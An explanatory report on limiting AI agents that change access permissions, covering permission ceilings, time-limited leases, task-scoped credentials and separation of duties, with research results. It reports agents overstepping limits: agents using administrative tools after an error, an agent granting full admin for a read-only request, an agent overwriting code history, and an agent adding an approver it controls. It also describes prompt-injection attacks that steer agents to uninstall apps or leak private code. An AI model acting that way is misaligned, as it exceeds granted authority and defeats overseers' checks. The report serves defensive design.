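Restricting an agent to proposing changes is a real limit only if its account lacks the authority to apply them. In one version that Microsoft documented, its agent ran as the administrator who had enabled it. Only the agent's software restricted it to proposals, so a fault in that software could have let it act with the administrator's full authority.

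The arrangement also depends on people rejecting bad proposals. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, randomly assigned 162 identity administrators to work with or without this agent on four tasks, such as merging policies and finding gaps in them. They tested whether its suggestions made administrators more productive. A company that relies on human approval also needs to know how often administrators accept a wrong suggestion, which it could measure by planting errors, as in access reviews.

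### Rules that consider where an instruction came from

A ceiling treats a request the same way whether it began with the user or with a malicious email. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and the programs it governs can't change that policy. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or untrusted. As the agents work, SEAgent graphs how information moves between the user, the agents, their tools and databases.

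One SEAgent rule blocks the use of a tool that can write or execute and is at least moderately sensitive if unchecked outside content has flowed toward it. In one example, a text message tells the agent reading it to ask a second agent to uninstall an app. The second agent has permission to uninstall apps, but SEAgent traces the request to the message and blocks it. A tool for editing permissions could have the same labels, so that an email couldn't cause an agent to give its sender access.

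No attack succeeded in Ji and colleagues' tests of SEAgent, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without protection. An earlier defense, IsolateGPT, lowered task success by as much as 34%. But SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so it could fail to block a mislabeled tool. It also lets users permanently allow a suspicious pattern when it prompts them about one, and a hurried user could gradually dismantle the policy this way.

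SEAgent is also built on the assumption that agents exceed their authority only when outside input prompts them to. The ToolPrivBench agents contradicted that assumption when they turned to administrative tools after a temporary error. SEAgent could therefore supplement a ceiling on an agent's permissions, but it couldn't replace one.

### What the guidance recommends

AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to choose permissions based on how much damage they would accept if it did. In its security guidance for agents, AWS recommends a boundary on every agent role and organization-wide policies against actions that no agent should ever take. AWS warns that without boundaries, agents may be able to create or edit policies and increase their own access. It describes a boundary as a maximum that an agent can't exceed even if its policies change. That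 is true when the policies on the agent's role change, but the exceptions for policies on resources still apply.

An international group that met in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made least privilege the first of its ten principles for managing agents. It recommends limiting an agent to what its current task needs and adjusting the limit as the task changes. It says developers should decide which actions are always off limits, and organizations that use agents should require new authorization for anything beyond the agreed scope. It also says an agent shouldn't gain extra access merely because it inherited broad permissions when it was set up. Microsoft's inheritable permissions make this kind of inheritance convenient, so a company that follows the advice would keep its templates very narrow.

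China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology goes further and recommends that agents never use administrator privileges. Taken literally, this would rule out most agents that manage access, including those with strict permission limits. Neither recommendation is binding.

### What strict ceilings cost

Companies have good reasons to delegate permission changes. AWS says that before permissions boundaries existed, central teams often had to create the roles and policies that developers needed. Microsoft says that people are often stuck until someone assigns them a role, and that their own department usually knows better than a central administrator who should have access. If an agent can't grant any permissions, all of this work goes back to the central team.

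Strict ceilings also give people a reason to lend agents their own accounts. A coding agent on a developer's computer uses whatever credentials the developer chooses, and AWS says that without further controls these are often the developer's administrator credentials. A ceiling on the company's agent roles doesn't limit an agent that uses those credentials. A boundary on the developer's role would, but it would limit the developer just as much.

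AWS offers a partial solution for agents that use a developer's credentials. When an agent works through one of AWS's own tool servers, the server marks each request, and a policy can deny marked requests. For example, the policy can stop the agent from deleting a stored file that the developer is allowed to delete. But many coding agents can also run commands directly on the developer's computer, and the policy doesn't block those requests because they reach AWS unmarked. AWS acknowledges this and suggests narrower roles, boundaries and, where possible, removing the agent's ability to run general commands.

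Giving agents their own accounts and stopping them from using people's accounts is more reliable. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity. The third includes organization-wide policies against agents taking on human roles, and the fourth includes boundaries on every agent role. This order makes sense because a boundary on an agent's role achieves little while the agent can still use a person's role.

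The agent's own account also needs enough access to do its work, or people will look for ways around the rule. A company could test this by counting how many agent sessions use people's credentials before and after it tightens a ceiling. If the number rises, some of the risk has moved to accounts that the ceiling doesn't cover.

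## Does just-in-time and time-limited access reduce the harm?

A ceiling limits which permissions an agent can use, but the agent may still hold the permitted ones all the time, even when it has no work to do. Security engineers call this *standing access*. The usual alternative is *just-in-time access*, in which the agent receives a permission when a task requires it and loses it afterwards.

### From eligibility to expiry

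Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, a service for controlling administrative roles, distinguishes between roles a user is eligible for and roles that are active. A user who is only eligible for a role cannot use its permissions.

Suppose a company makes its onboarding agent eligible for a role that can edit group memberships. The agent receives a ticket to give five new analysts access, and it requests the role for an hour, citing the ticket. Either a person approves the request or the system approves it automatically under a policy, perhaps after checking that the ticket exists and is still open. The system then activates the role, and the agent adds the analysts. Checks can continue after activation, and AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a policy before it runs. When the hour is up, the system withdraws the role, even if the agent hasn't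 finished. Access that the system automatically ends at a set time is called a *lease*.

How much just-in-time access protects against a hijacked agent depends mostly on how requests are approved. If a policy accepts every well-formed request, an attacker who controls the agent can get a role by making the agent request it. The company should then count that role as if the agent held it permanently when calculating the agent's reach. The time limit still helps if someone steals a credential and tries to use it after it has expired, and each request leaves a record that a reviewer can compare with the tickets.

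### Evidence from human administrators

Google has published an estimate of what this kind of control prevents. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes Google's program for removing engineers' direct access to the systems its users depend on. Under the program's main rule, every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an audited emergency route.

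In Google's design, engineers normally have no direct access to a service, and temporary access is the emergency route. An engineer who wants to change a service sends the request to a proxy, a program that sits between engineers and the service. The proxy requests approval through an approval service, which notifies the people who can approve. Once one of them agrees, the proxy makes the change. If the proxy is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of a group with direct access.

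Google's engineers extrapolated from a sample of outage reports and estimated that the program could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages within its scope, with savings well above the cost of adopting it. They judged what would have happened rather than comparing teams with and without the controls. The 13% also covers the whole program, including peer review, safety checks and limits on the speed of changes, so the share due to temporary access must be smaller. The estimate also leaves out wrong grants that cause no outage, which is most of them.

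The chance of an outage rises with the number of people who have access. In the talk's example, 14 engineers run a service and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, so the chance of at least one outage is 1.4%. With 100 such services and 1,400 engineers, it exceeds 75%. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the same calculation applies to a company that runs 1,400 agent sessions with powerful access. The agents' errors may also cluster, because sessions that share a model and a prompt are likely to make the same mistake.

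Google still describes automation, safe proxies and audited emergency access as its goal for maintenance. Under that rule, an AI agent's changes should go through a proxy rather than count as automation. Czapiński and Wolafka prefer automation because engineers have to fix a faulty program only once, while people keep making mistakes and new people keep joining. A language model chooses its steps afresh each time, so it is more like an engineer than a program.

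Vendors' claims are weaker evidence. Microsoft says that adding its AI assistant to Privileged Identity Management cuts investigation time "dramatically", but that claim is about administrators' time, not harm prevented. A direct test would compare permission-related incidents in teams that had given up standing access with those in similar teams that had kept it.

### What an agent can do in an hour

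Standing access lasts 8,760 hours a year. Three one-hour activations a week add up to 156 hours a year, or 1.8% of that. An intruder who arrives at a random moment and can't trigger an activation is therefore about 98% less likely to find the access active.

The agent's own mistakes don't shrink in the same way, because it makes them while it is working, which is when the role is active. An agent that makes ten changes a minute can make 600 in one of those hours, and each lasts until somebody removes it. A rough measure of what remains is

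Exposure = number of changes × share that are wrong × hours each wrong change lasts

Suppose 1% of the 600 changes are wrong grants and a review finds them after 90 days, or 2,160 hours. These figures are invented, but they illustrate which limits matter.

| Arrangement | Wrong grants | Hours each lasts | Exposure in grant-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 6 | 2,160 | 12,960 |
| One-hour activation | 6 | 2,160 | 12,960 |
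| One-hour activation, at most 60 changes | 0.6 on average | 2,160 | 1,296 |
| One-hour activation, eight-hour lease on each grant | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| One-hour activation, both limits | 0.6 on average | 8 | 4.8 |

The activation limit alone makes no difference here, because the agent finishes all its work within the hour. An organization needs a lease on the agent's authority, to limit when it can act, and a lease on each grant it makes, to limit what remains afterwards. The lease on authority also does not help if the agent can give itself a permanent grant during its active hour, which is one reason to combine leases with a ceiling.

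### Leases on the grants an agent makes

A lease helps prevent surplus access from building up, because the grant expires unless someone acts to keep it. For example, the company could let its onboarding agent give analysts access for a week, and make it permanent only when their manager confirms it. If the agent adds the wrong person and nobody notices, that person loses access after a week.

Managers may confirm renewals without looking, as they do in access reviews. Leases that are too short encourage this by producing many renewal requests for access that people obviously need. Short leases would be sensible for powerful or unusual grants, and longer ones for ordinary membership of a person's own team.

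Some permission changes are hard to put a time limit on. If an agent removes someone's access, an automatic expiry would restore it, which is useful if the removal was a mistake but dangerous if the person has left the company. A changed server tag has no natural expiry, so software would have to record the old value and put it back. When a membership expires, that also doesn't undo what its holder did in the meantime, such as creating an access key for another account.

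### Caps on the number of changes

Czapiński and Wolafka recommend limiting how fast any system can change production, so that an error reaches only part of it at first. They also describe a safety service that can refuse a change or freeze all changes during an outage. A similar cap could stop the agent after 60 permission changes until a person or an independent check has covered a sample of them.

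If the remaining 540 changes run in later batches, the agent will eventually make the same six errors. The cap helps only if someone notices a problem between batches, so the third row of the table is a best case.

A cap should also cover the number of people and permissions a change affects, because one edit to a group rule can change access for a whole department. Some products already limit how much an agent handles. Microsoft's agent for sign-in rules examines at most 300 users and 150 applications in one run, and considers only four pairs of similar policies for merging. Microsoft lists these as limitations rather than safety measures, but they have a similar effect. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregation, the combined effect of many individually acceptable actions, as one of two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

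### Elastic least privilege

Ordinary leases don't discourage an agent from requesting more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues propose charging for authority by the minute, in a scheme they call *elastic least privilege*. The idea goes back to a 2004 proposal that US intelligence agencies price access to documents in risk tokens. People found such prices a burden, but software can compare prices before every action. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the scheme has to enforce its budget.

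The agent begins with a *baseline*, a small set of permissions it always holds free of charge. Its owner also sets an *envelope*, the most it can obtain without a change of policy, and the organization's security team sets a ceiling. Anything above the baseline comes as a lease and costs units from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

Cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the weight of one permission the agent has leased: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h is a surcharge for repeated requests, which begins at 1 and fades once the agent stops asking. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside, because together they let a malicious message steal private information. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, then

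s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three elements present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses the third element. Elements still count toward the session after a lease ends, because an agent that has read private data may still have it in its context.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent works with 50 repositories. Its baseline lets it read issues in two public ones, and those issues already count as untrusted input. Its budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. At minute 40, a user asks it to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories.

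Reading the code would use 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository opens a channel to the outside, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent therefore leases only read access while it looks for the fault. At minute 46 it adds write access, and the surcharge for a second request brings the total rate to about 14 units a minute. It pushes the fix and returns both permissions at minute 52. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units and left write access open more than three times as long.

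In a second example, a malicious issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent leases read access to eight private repositories, but its remaining budget can't cover a ninth. It keeps asking, and the owner receives a single request covering 22 more repositories. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all eight leases. The ceiling, not the budget, prevents the agent from publishing the code.

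Nobody has evaluated the elastic least privilege proposal. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate it, and the agent in the build example returns its permissions because the example assumes it would. The scheme can guarantee a limit on the total authority held above the baseline, weighted by power and time. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can act only through the system that issues the leases. A code interpreter with its own role, like those Unit 42 found at AWS, would break that assumption.

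The scheme has a further gap for agents that administer permissions. The paper's example forbids administrative changes, so the paper never works out how much of the budget one would use. Under its rule that the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, an administrative lease would last at most 6 minutes and 40 seconds. An agent making ten changes a minute could make 66 in that time, and they would use no more of the budget than a single change. A company adopting the scheme for such an agent would need to count each change against the budget and put a lease on each grant.

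Parkinson and colleagues' experiment with privilege labels tested one part of the idea, whether agents respond to seeing how much privilege each tool carries. It had no budget or leases, and its labels didn't depend on what access the agent already held. When the labels were combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, the share of tasks completed fell by about 5 percentage points for both Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, although both completed more tasks without using a powerful tool.

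### Narrowing permissions to one task

A lease limits how long an agent holds a permission, but the permission itself can also be narrowed. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) isolated the effect of narrowing. Five small language models worked on 128 simulated tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Each task contained a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Hagverdiyev recorded what the model asked to do next, then submitted the same request under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task.

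Between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid requests led to a harmful action with the broad credential, depending on the model, and none did with the narrow credentials. The models were equally compromised in both cases, so the difference came entirely from enforcement. Adding cryptographic protection against stolen tokens, or a separate policy program, prevented no further harm in this test.

The zero is partly a result of the experiment's design, because Hagverdiyev wrote each task's limits knowing which actions the attacks would request. The experiment confirms that a correct limit contains a compromised agent, but it doesn't address who will write a correct limit for each of an agent's thousands of tasks.

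In *Progent*, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. For example, the policy might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. A solver, the kind of program AWS uses to compare policies, checks whether each update adds permissions. The system applies updates that only narrow the policy and holds the others for approval.

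Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Progent* on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a human approver would have had few decisions to make.

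However, the researchers approved every expansion automatically in these main tests, to represent a careless user. The low attack rates therefore reflect how well the model wrote its policies, not the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. In a separate comparison, denying every expansion was safer, and having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced successful attacks to zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the update mechanism to relax the limits. The approval step can stop that only if the approver sometimes refuses.

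*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows an agent's access at each step. It classifies tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. The agent normally sees all the low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools for those calls, and a second language model decides whether each call fits the progress of the task. When it proposes both kinds, the high-risk calls have to wait.

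On 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 versions with injected attacks, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's own defenses, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. But if a hijacked agent proposes a single high-risk call, the filter makes that tool available, and the second model is the only protection left. An agent that edits permissions would constantly depend on the second model's judgment, since every grant is a lasting change.

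The narrowest of these systems, PAuth, authorizes exact operations. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that permission to make transfers covers any amount to anyone, even if the user only asked to send $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, each service uses the user's request to determine which call it should receive. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 to the right recipient and refuses $101. Services sign the values they supply, so the agent can't alter the balance on the way.

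In the researchers' test, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. It assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. "Add Alice to the readers of the 2021 applications folder until Friday" would be clear enough, but "give Alice what she needs for the applications" would not. Sharma and colleagues' statement that no permission remains after the task applies only to the agent's own permission. Alice's would remain unless the request included an end date.

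### Authority that lapses with its evidence

A lease ends at a preset time, but the reasons for trusting an agent may disappear earlier. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. For example, tests showing that a trading agent performs well in calm markets become irrelevant during a severe disruption. The system would then lower the agent's limits or let it only make recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed.

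The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. An order might be approved under version 41, then wait in a queue while new evidence lowers the agent's limit, creating version 42. When the order reaches the front, the system rejects it because its approval is out of date. The same check could apply to permission changes waiting in a deployment pipeline. For example, if a company replaced the model behind its onboarding agent, every change the old model had queued would need fresh approval.

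Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker. The design also depends on someone recording which evidence supports which authority. If nobody has recorded that the agent's tests covered only one version of the model, replacing the model won't trigger anything.

### Interrupted work and oversized requests

Narrow and temporary permissions make some tasks fail. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of narrowly scoped tokens as extra infrastructure, more complicated workflows and less autonomy for the agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a method that hides risky tools until there is trusted evidence of authorization, and the method includes a setting that trades safety against task success.

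Agents also differ in how they respond to a refusal. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, Qwen3 4B continued safely after every denial, but Mistral 7B did so only about 54% of the time. Taking no further action counted as continuing safely, so Qwen3 4B's result doesn't show that it completed the tasks. No agent did harm after a denial, and the narrow credentials never blocked a permitted request. Limits written by a language model or a busy administrator would probably block some permitted requests.

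If an agent's access expires in the middle of a task, the result can be worse than if access had been refused at the start. Suppose an agent is moving 200 people from an old group to a new one, which takes 400 changes, and its access expires after 20 minutes. At ten changes a minute, it will have made half of them. If it started by removing everyone from the old group, all 200 people will be locked out. If it moved one person at a time, adding them to the new group before removing them from the old one, 100 people will have moved and the rest will still have their old access. Agents with short-lived access should therefore work in steps that are safe to stop after, and check the time left before starting each one.

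Delays and interruptions also encourage people to request too much access. An administrator whose agent has twice run out of time may request a broader role for eight hours, which undoes much of the benefit. Organizations can check for this by comparing the access each agent requested with what it used. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, which would reveal a similar problem.

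Temporary access conflicted with unattended work in Microsoft's agent for sign-in rules. In the 2025 preview, the agent ran every 24 hours under the identity of the administrator who had enabled it. Microsoft told customers to avoid setting it up from an account that needed temporary role activation, because the agent might fail to authenticate. This advice in effect steered customers toward using an administrator account with standing access.

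That advice no longer holds. According to Microsoft's current guide, agents turned on after November 17, 2025 don't use the administrator's identity. Older agents can still fail if the administrator's role isn't active when they run, and Microsoft tells those customers to give the agent its own identity. Ten of the 11 permissions Microsoft lists for that identity are read-only, and the other lets the agent create policies in report-only mode. Microsoft solved the problem with narrow standing access rather than temporary access. Daily activation would add a way to fail and very little protection for an agent that needs the same modest permissions every day.

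## Can separation of duties work when an agent is one of the parties?

Temporary access offers little protection if the approver accepts every request. For sensitive operations, organizations therefore often require two parties, so that whoever requests a change can't also approve it. Banks and armies used this rule, called *separation of duties*, long before computers. An agent can weaken each of the rule's three assumptions, which are that the parties are distinct, that they judge independently, and that the approver understands the change.

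### Two keys, four steps

Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security as "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In a passage quoted by Levchenko (*Principles*, 2017), they argue that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Once different parties hold the keys, no "single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The key holders can be "programs, organizations, or individuals", so the original principle doesn't exclude agents.

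Clark and Wilson applied the idea to business in 1987. Their example has four steps: ordering goods, recording the invoice, confirming that the goods arrived and authorizing payment. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri explain in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that a company might require at least three people for the four steps and never let one person both order and pay. Clark and Wilson's reason was that a computer can't check whether the goods arrived, so its records can agree with each other and still be false. Involving people who each see a different part of the purchase helps keep the records consistent with what happened. Similarly, when an agent asks to give Alice access to a project, a second party that reads only the agent's request can't check whether Alice has joined the project.

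Separation of duties has two forms. Under the *static* form, nobody holds both permissions. Under the *dynamic* form, a clerk can hold both but can't use them on the same transaction, so she could pay for desks a colleague ordered but not for chairs she ordered herself. Nash and Poland describe a widely used commercial product for financial transactions that enforces a separation rule, and they say a dynamic rule can work efficiently in practice.

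Just-in-time access can defeat static separation of duties. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, then gains the permission to pay and pays for his own order, without ever holding both permissions at once. An agent that leases one role at a time could do the same within minutes. Forbidding both roles in a single session doesn't help, because the agent can end one session and start another. The system has to keep track of who performed each step of each transaction, or close Bob's open orders before it changes his permissions.

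### Why these rules are hard to check

Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and at least k parties must take part. The static rule holds if, for every group of k − 1 identities,

P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of p₁, …, pₙ

where P(u) is the set of permissions that identity u holds. In the purchasing example, Alice's roles let her confirm deliveries and authorize payments, and Bob's let him place orders and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay. But together they can complete all four steps, which breaks the three-person rule.

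A program can check a two-party rule by looking at each identity once. With 1,000 identities, it has to check 499,500 pairs for a three-party rule and about 166 million groups of three for a four-party rule. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means a program can quickly confirm a proposed violation, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists.

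As a shortcut, many systems declare certain roles mutually exclusive. Checking that nobody holds two exclusive roles is easy, but checking that the exclusions guarantee the intended rule is coNP-complete, even for a two-party rule with exclusions between pairs of roles. This is because there can be many ways to collect the permissions for a task. If a task needs 20 permissions and each comes with any of three roles, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to rule out. Existing solvers can often handle problems of this type, but when Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a related safety question in a newer access-control model, real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed their algorithm close to its worst case.

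An agent that edits roles can also break separation of duties without giving anyone two mutually exclusive roles. If it adds the payment permission to the engineering role, which already allows ordering, every engineer can order and pay. A company therefore has to check for violations whenever a role's permissions change, as well as when someone joins a role.

### How often does a second party catch a mistake?

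Saltzer and Schroeder argue for two keys on logical grounds, without measuring error rates. Industry practice doesn't provide that measurement either. Google's estimate of the outages it could have prevented doesn't isolate the effect of peer review. Amazon's decision to require peer review after the Kiro outage shows what its managers expected from reviewers, but it isn't evidence of how much reviewers catch.

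The most direct measurements come from people approving a coding agent's commands. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) is the source of the often-repeated figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure is an error rate, and both posts promote a feature that replaces the prompts with an automated checker.

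The August post includes an error rate. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

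Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the checker allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed, so human review was less effective on the commands where it was most needed. However, six refusals are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and people might take more care with a company's payroll permissions.

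Among real-world sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

A permission prompt is also a poor example of separation of duties, because the person approving it wants the task finished. An independent administrator would have less reason to approve. The form of the request seems to matter too, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The plan rejections show that people read plans, though some must be about taste rather than safety.

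### Two accounts, one party

Software that enforces separation of duties checks that the proposer and the approver use different accounts. If an agent proposes a change under its own account and can also use its developer's credentials, it can approve the change as the developer, and the log will show two parties. A developer can also tell an agent to propose a change and then approve it personally. The developer might catch the agent's mistakes this way, but no second person reviews the developer's decision.

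Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal", the entity that receives authorizations, as the unit of accountability. By that standard, five agents run by one engineer count as one party, no matter how many accounts they have. Agents made from the same Microsoft blueprint also count as one party, because they share its credentials.

When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so the task looks fully authorized to the second agent. Anthropic therefore checks the handoff itself, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose the task. The same problem arises if a proposing agent writes the approving agent's instructions.

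An agent that can change permissions could create its own approver. If the onboarding agent can edit the group whose members approve access requests, it can add another account that it controls. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to change the list of approvers or the rule that requires their approval.

### Approvals that agents can already give

Microsoft lets agents hold several approving roles, including Customer LockBox Access Approver. Customer Lockbox requires Microsoft's support engineers to get a customer's approval before they open that customer's data. An agent in this role could approve an engineer's request without having any access to the data. Parisel calls this kind of authority "gatekeeping".

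The AI Administrator role combines duties that a careful company would separate. According to Microsoft's March 2026 notice, people with the role can approve permissions for agents, create and delete agents, and manage their credentials. An agent with the same powers could create a second agent and then approve its access. Microsoft says the role maintains "clear separation of duties", which is true in one respect, because the role can't approve certain Graph permissions. Those still need a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator, and agents can't hold either role.

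The list also includes the roles Organizational Messages Writer and Organizational Messages Approver. Giving both to one agent would defeat the purpose of separating them. The stakes are lower here, but an administrator picking roles from a long list could easily make this mistake.

### When both parties make the same mistake

Suppose a share p of an agent's changes are wrong, and a reviewer approves a share m of those wrong changes. Then

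Wrong changes that get through = p × m

If 1% of an agent's changes are wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, one change in 1,000 is an error that gets through. But the company might have measured that 10% on errors made by people. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and misses 60% of the agent's errors, six changes in 1,000 are errors that get through. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

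*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) meastures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This measure is useful for approval because a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the requester will agree, while one that makes a different mistake will probably still object.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
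|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Buying the second agent from another vendor should help somewhat, but the buyer would have to test the particular pair. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and choosing among fixed answers is quite different from reviewing a policy.

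*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are more dramatic but deserve less weight, because the paper calculates each error by subtracting what happened from the model's prediction, so some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

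Code review is closer to checking permissions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no model that reviewed code reliably. Lenient models accepted most wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. Agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Excess access is likely to be at least as hard to catch by testing.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection. It recommends several independent reviewers, potentially on different models, that can answer "I don't know" and must all agree. It acknowledges that a model family may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this risk is a reason to require a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but acknowledges that none of the research it cites directly measured the failures that a writing model and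 a reviewing model share when there is no outside check.

A company that switches to a stronger reviewer may get better results because of that model's ability, whether or not its independence helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared different models' reviews of the same 30 pieces of AI-written work, and notes that this design can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its ability.

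Using different models for the proposing and reviewing agents offers little protection when both read the same false document. If someone forges a ticket showing that Alice's manager has approved her access, the proposing agent will find the request in order, and so will any reviewer, agent or human, who checks only the ticket. The reviewer needs to check a source that the requester can't edit, such as the personnel record, or ask the manager.

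### Does the approver understand the change?

Microsoft's trial of its agent for sign-in rules gives some idea of how well administrators could judge such an agent's proposals. Bono and colleagues, all at Microsoft, recruited 162 freelancers with experience in identity management, about 80% of whom reported more than three years of it. All participants worked on the same four tasks with read-only access to a simulated small organization. The researchers randomly assigned 79 of them to also receive the agent's suggestions, while the other 83 worked without the agent. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, and the fastest and most accurate participants earned more.

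| Task | Score without the agent | Score with it | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose two similar policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| All four tasks, out of 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

Total accuracy was 48% higher with the agent. The 43% time saving compares the assisted group with an estimate of how long the unassisted group would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Without that adjustment, average total time was about 35% lower with the agent.

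The second task matters most for approval. Participants had a list of recommended security policies and had to say which ones the organization lacked. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of missing policies they found with the share of their answers that were right. A perfect score is 1. Administrators scored 0.15 without the agent and only 0.46 with its help. An administrator who does so poorly alone is poorly placed to check an agent's claim that a policy is missing.

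The trial is good evidence that the agent made these administrators faster and more accurate, but much weaker evidence about whether they would act as a check on it. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure over-reliance. They also didn't score the agent's suggestions alone, so we can't tell whether the administrators corrected its mistakes, copied them or rejected good advice. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, a language model graded the rollout plans, and read-only access meant no mistake could lock anyone out.

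### Keeping the parties apart

The agent first needs its own account, with no way to use its developer's. The system should record which person or team controls each account, so that it can refuse an approval from anyone who controls the agent that made the request. It also has to track each change from proposal to completion, because Bob's trick gets around any rule that checks only current permissions.

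Each approval should also cover only one exact change. Suppose a manager approves adding Alice to the readers of the 2021 applications folder until Friday. The system can store a short fingerprint of that change with the approval, then compare it with the fingerprint of the change it is about to apply. If the agent has since altered the folder, the person or the date, the fingerprints won't match and the approval will no longer be valid.

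This would address a weakness in Anthropic's automated checker, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" had not authorized the agent to overwrite the code's history. Checking a fingerprint doesn't require interpreting what the user meant.

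A different kind of checker is more useful than a second copy of the agent. Permission changes are easier to check than most code because software can calculate what new access a policy allows without asking a model. The software can't determine whether someone should have that access, so a reviewer still has to compare the result with the request. When an employee asked for read-only billing access and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, Anthropic's checker flagged the mismatch.

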